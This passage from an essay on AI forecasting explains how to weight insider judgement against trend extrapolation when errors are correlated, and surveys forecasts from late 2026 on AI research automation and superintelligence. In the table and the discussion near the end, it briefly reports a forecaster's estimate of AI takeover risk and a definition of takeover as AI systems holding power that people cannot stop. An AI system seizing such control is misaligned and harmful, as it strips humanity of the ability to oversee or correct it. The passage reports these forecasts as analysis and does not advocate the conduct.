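5. What does the speaker lose by being wrong, and would they have said the same thing anyway? A researcher who tells colleagues that their own project will fail has something to lose and little to gain, so the warning is worth taking seriously. A founder who is raising money would probably predict a breakthrough within two years whether or not the latest results were good. Even if the founder sincerely believes it, hearing the prediction gives an outsider almost no reason to change their own.

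## How should judgement and extrapolation be combined?

A reader who thinks an insider's forecast is informative still has to decide how far to move from the trend towards it. Suppose the trend puts AI's time horizon at 20 hours at the end of next year, and an insider expects 80. The insider's forecast is two doublings above the trend, so weighting the two equally means going up one doubling, to 40 hours. Whether equal weights are sensible depends on how large each forecast's errors usually are and how often both are wrong in the same direction.

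### The weight that minimises error

Call the typical size of the trend's errors s1 and that of the insider's errors s2 (strictly, these are standard deviations), and call the correlation between the two sets of errors r. Assume that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. If the insider gets a weight of w and the trend gets the rest, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

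(1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

Sharing the weight keeps the first two terms small, because independent errors partly cancel out. The third term grows with r, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

Suppose the insider's errors are usually one and a half times as large as the trend's, so that s1 = 1 and s2 = 1.5. The trend's typical error on its own is then 1, and the combinations compare as follows:

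| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the insider | Typical error at that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

If the insider's errors are uncorrelated with the trend's, the insider should get almost a third of the weight despite being much less accurate, and the combined forecast's errors are 17% smaller than the trend's. With a correlation of 0.5 the improvement is only 2%, and at two-thirds the insider adds nothing. In the opening example, the insider's weight is 0.31 with no correlation and 0.14 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives combined forecasts of about 31 and 24 hours.

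If the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is above two-thirds, the best weight on the insider's forecast is negative, which means moving away from it. When the forecasts share most of their errors and the insider's are larger, an insider forecast far above the trend is a sign that both are too high. But nobody knows the correlations in AI forecasting well enough to rely on this, so zero is a safer weight.

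Independence can therefore matter as much as accuracy. A colleague who is as accurate as the trend, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the trend's, would reduce the combined error by less than 3%, compared with 17% for the less accurate but independent insider. The relevant correlation is between the forecasters' errors, since two good forecasters will often agree because both are right.

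Few insiders have answered enough questions for anyone to estimate these quantities, but small errors in the weight do little harm. Using 0.14 when 0.31 would be best still achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. Using 0.31 when 0.14 would be best makes the forecast less than 1% worse than the trend alone, so giving a credible insider a small weight is fairly safe. Consistent biases need to be corrected first, as Todd tries to do by lengthening the timelines company leaders give.

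### How many independent voices are there?

People who forecast AI mostly look at the same charts. Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Cotra and Anthropic's Schrittwieser also started from it. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, as Naam argues, all their forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

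Shared assumptions are harder to spot than shared data. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 review, found that most recent median forecasts put transformative AI 10 to 40 years away. Many relied on the assumption that models would keep improving with scale. The review advised caution about the similarity between forecasts, partly because of information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and so add little evidence of their own.

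Three forecasts in November 2026 drew directly or indirectly on the same METR report, so counting them as separate evidence would count that report three times. METR published the report, an assessment of Anthropic, on the 5th, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier on the 10th. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, then said in an interview that superintelligence might be a year away. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR's finding was one of the things that changed his view. The next day, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview had given him further reason to shorten his own timelines.

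The forecasts also rest partly on different evidence, though. Christiano also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. A useful check is to suppose that the shared source is wrong and ask which forecasts would change. If METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration, most of the AI Futures Project's calculations would give later dates, but the mathematical results would still support Christiano's forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relies less on METR and more on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

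If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for correlated opinions, even a hundred forecasters are worth slightly less than two independent ones. After hearing from a few forecasters in the same circle, a reader learns more from somebody with different evidence than from another member of that circle, even if the outsider is less accurate.

Letting forecasters see each other's answers can also make them look more certain than they should be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey on how AI affects biological risks. The range of forecasts narrowed notably after participants saw both the results of a laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. The trial was new evidence, so some convergence was reasonable, but we can't tell from the narrowing alone how much came from the trial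 and how much from wanting to agree with the group. Asking for forecasts after participants see the trial results, and again after they see each other's forecasts, would separate the two.

### Averages, track records and stated reasons

A plain average is the simplest way to combine forecasts because there are no weights to estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the group's medians were much more accurate than individuals' forecasts, though they didn't beat the trend rule. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and averaging a forecast with a much less accurate one can make it worse, as equal weighting did in the table.

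People often combine forecasts by averaging only the medians, which discards much of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical expert's range is therefore only about 70% as wide as the panel's (the square root of a half). Pooling every expert's full range captures both sources of uncertainty.

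Another approach gives more weight to people who have done well before. The best-known version is Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke. Alongside the real questions, experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the researcher knows but they don't, giving ranges instead of single numbers. Each expert's weight depends on their calibration and how narrow their ranges are, and badly calibrated experts get no weight. For example, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth on only four of ten seed questions is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts.

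This approach can work only if forecasting skill lasts, and there is good evidence that it does on short-range questions. In the tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. But the seed questions have to resemble the real ones. AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmarks well and revenue badly in the same survey, and in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy showed no link to beliefs about distant risks. A good record on benchmarks should therefore earn a forecaster more weight on next year's benchmarks, but very little extra on the date of human-level AI.

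There are also too few scored AI questions to set precise weights for judgement and extrapolation. Two of the four results in the first year of Steinhardt's contest fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of four about 5% of the time, even if the questions were independent. The forecasters were probably overconfident, but four questions are too few to justify ignoring their judgement.

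The third method is to start from the trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. The best evidence for this comes from the sales managers, whose large changes helped more than their small ones. Forecasters can also check a stated reason later and reverse the adjustment if the reason turns out to be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

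Stating the reason also makes double counting easier to notice. Reinforcement learning probably helped speed up growth from 2024 onwards. A forecaster who adds something for reinforcement learning therefore counts it twice if they are extending the trend since 2024, but not if they are extending the trend since 2019.

For questions with a usable trend, the third method seems the best of the three, because it needs neither a long record of scored forecasts nor a group of independent people. It still depends on choosing a sensible trend, and it will be slow to respond when an insider has learned something important but can't reveal it. Giving that insider's number a small weight, as the formula does, is a reasonable substitute for knowing the reason behind it.

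### When there is no trend to extend

If the trend is useless, s1 is very large and the formula gives judgement nearly all the weight, however bad the judgement is. Such a forecast therefore needs a much wider range than one for next year's benchmarks.

Many AI questions have no trend that answers them directly, even though they appear to. For example, Lifland and colleagues admit that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, so forecasters have to judge that before they can extrapolate to a date.

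One way to make such judgements more useful is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely an event would be if AI passed a particular test. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with ten superforecasters and eight experts chosen for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, both overall and given several hypothetical test results.

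The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in any two years before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

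| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Four extreme events in society | Over 18% for each | Below 0.5% for each |

The first two rows suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would soon be able to do long research projects. When they assumed that it could, the gap between them shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The superforecasters' answers also imply that they thought the result was at most 44% likely, because they gave 8% overall and 18% if the result came in, and 44% of 18% is about 8%.

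The experts' answer is harder to understand, since learning that AI could outperform human researchers barely changed it. Perhaps most of them already expected this, or thought that something else, such as a shortage of chips, would limit progress. The median of only eight answers can also hide changes in opposite directions. The experts did respond to a different hypothetical, judging a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

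Conditional forecasts also show which tests are worth running. Both groups said they would learn little from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that take about a day, because many already expected one by 2027. One participant saw superhuman coding as more or less the default outcome. Another thought AI would probably reach the score partly because developers would train it for the test, which would not give it broader skills.

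The last row of the table shows a different kind of disagreement, which more evidence about the pace of AI research would not settle. The extreme events included global energy use doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID. Experts and superforecasters both thought these more likely if progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between their forecasts remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that general AI had arrived, and expected it to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant general AI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

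Averaging these answers would hide the disagreement, and the result would depend heavily on the averaging method. The ordinary mean of 18% and 0.5% is about 9%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Epoch AI used for its judgement-based forecasts, gives about 3%.

METR treats the results as only suggestive. The experts were not representative of the field, some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR's later finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled does not settle the main question either. Two years at twice the 2018–2024 pace would bring four years' worth of progress instead of six. But METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own pace in 2024 and 2025, which may already have been faster than the pilot's baseline.

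The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger effort, a round of the institute's expert panel designed to ask whether AI's help with AI development would lead to an explosion of capabilities.

### The disagreement of November 2026

The same kinds of disagreement appeared in November 2026, this time among people who had all seen much stronger AI. Their forecasts are easy to confuse because they concern different events:

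| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Below 50% in 2027, but not far below |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year |
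| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Self-accelerating AI research that leads to AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind | The same | 10–20% within three years |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts and Christiano's one-in-three estimate assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Christiano gave his estimate as a private citizen in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He sits on a board connected to OpenAI, but the reasons Constantin reports were public, so his forecast isn't evidence that he has seen something new inside the company.

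By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and his colleagues want to find out whether testing could safely become faster. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

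Some of this disagreement is about what the milestones mean. An AI company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and governments took decades to adapt, and then both the AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues would be right. A takeover, however, would not depend on institutions adapting. In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines it as AI systems being in charge, with people who tried to stop them as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely within a few years can't also expect AI's effects to come only as fast as organisations adapt.

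The trends are less controversial, since everyone discussed here expects rapid progress to continue on tasks that are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The evidence that shifted Christiano's view mostly concerns tasks that are easy to check, since a mathematical proof can be checked and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace covers well-specified tasks. The rejected papers show that AI could not yet do open-ended research well enough, but one round of tests can't show how fast it is improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly, which would give forecasters trend data on open-ended research, where they now have almost none.

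In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI could keep making AI research more efficient, with a fixed supply of chips, until years of progress took months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this soon.

Tom Davidson, whose simple model supplied one of the AI Futures Project's dates, divides the mechanism into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more research even when computing power is scarce, and the research has to produce better AI. METR's report made Davidson much more confident about the first step and slightly more confident about the other two. On the second step, the report is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without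 faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson now expects full automation sooner, but thinks whether progress would then keep accelerating "could still go either way". He and the AI Futures Project used the same report, but he ended up less confident, so this part of their disagreement comes from how they interpret it.

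Splitting a forecast into steps shows how much one mechanism can matter. Suppose two people both give a 70% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2029. If that happens, one thinks there is a 70% chance that the feedback would be strong enough to produce superintelligence quickly, and the other says 20%. Their overall forecasts are 49% and 14%, close to the published gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil. These inputs are invented, and Erdil probably also expects automation later, since his median for full automation is 2040. But if the gap did come from disagreement about the feedback, evidence that automation was getting closer would raise both forecasts without bringing them much closer together.

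A reader who finds both people equally credible can reasonably average their probabilities, which gives about 32%. Averaging their dates makes less sense, because the midpoint between 2027 and 2040 falls in the early 2030s, when neither of them considers the event especially likely. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, likewise discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

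Waiting until 2029 may not settle the argument. Suppose Kokotajlo gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by then and Erdil gives it 15%. Its arrival would be 3.3 times as likely on Kokotajlo's forecast as on Erdil's (50 ÷ 15). If it doesn't arrive, that outcome would be only 1.7 times as likely on Erdil's forecast as on Kokotajlo's (85 ÷ 50), which is weak evidence. Erdil's predictions for 2027 allow an earlier check on his judgement. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
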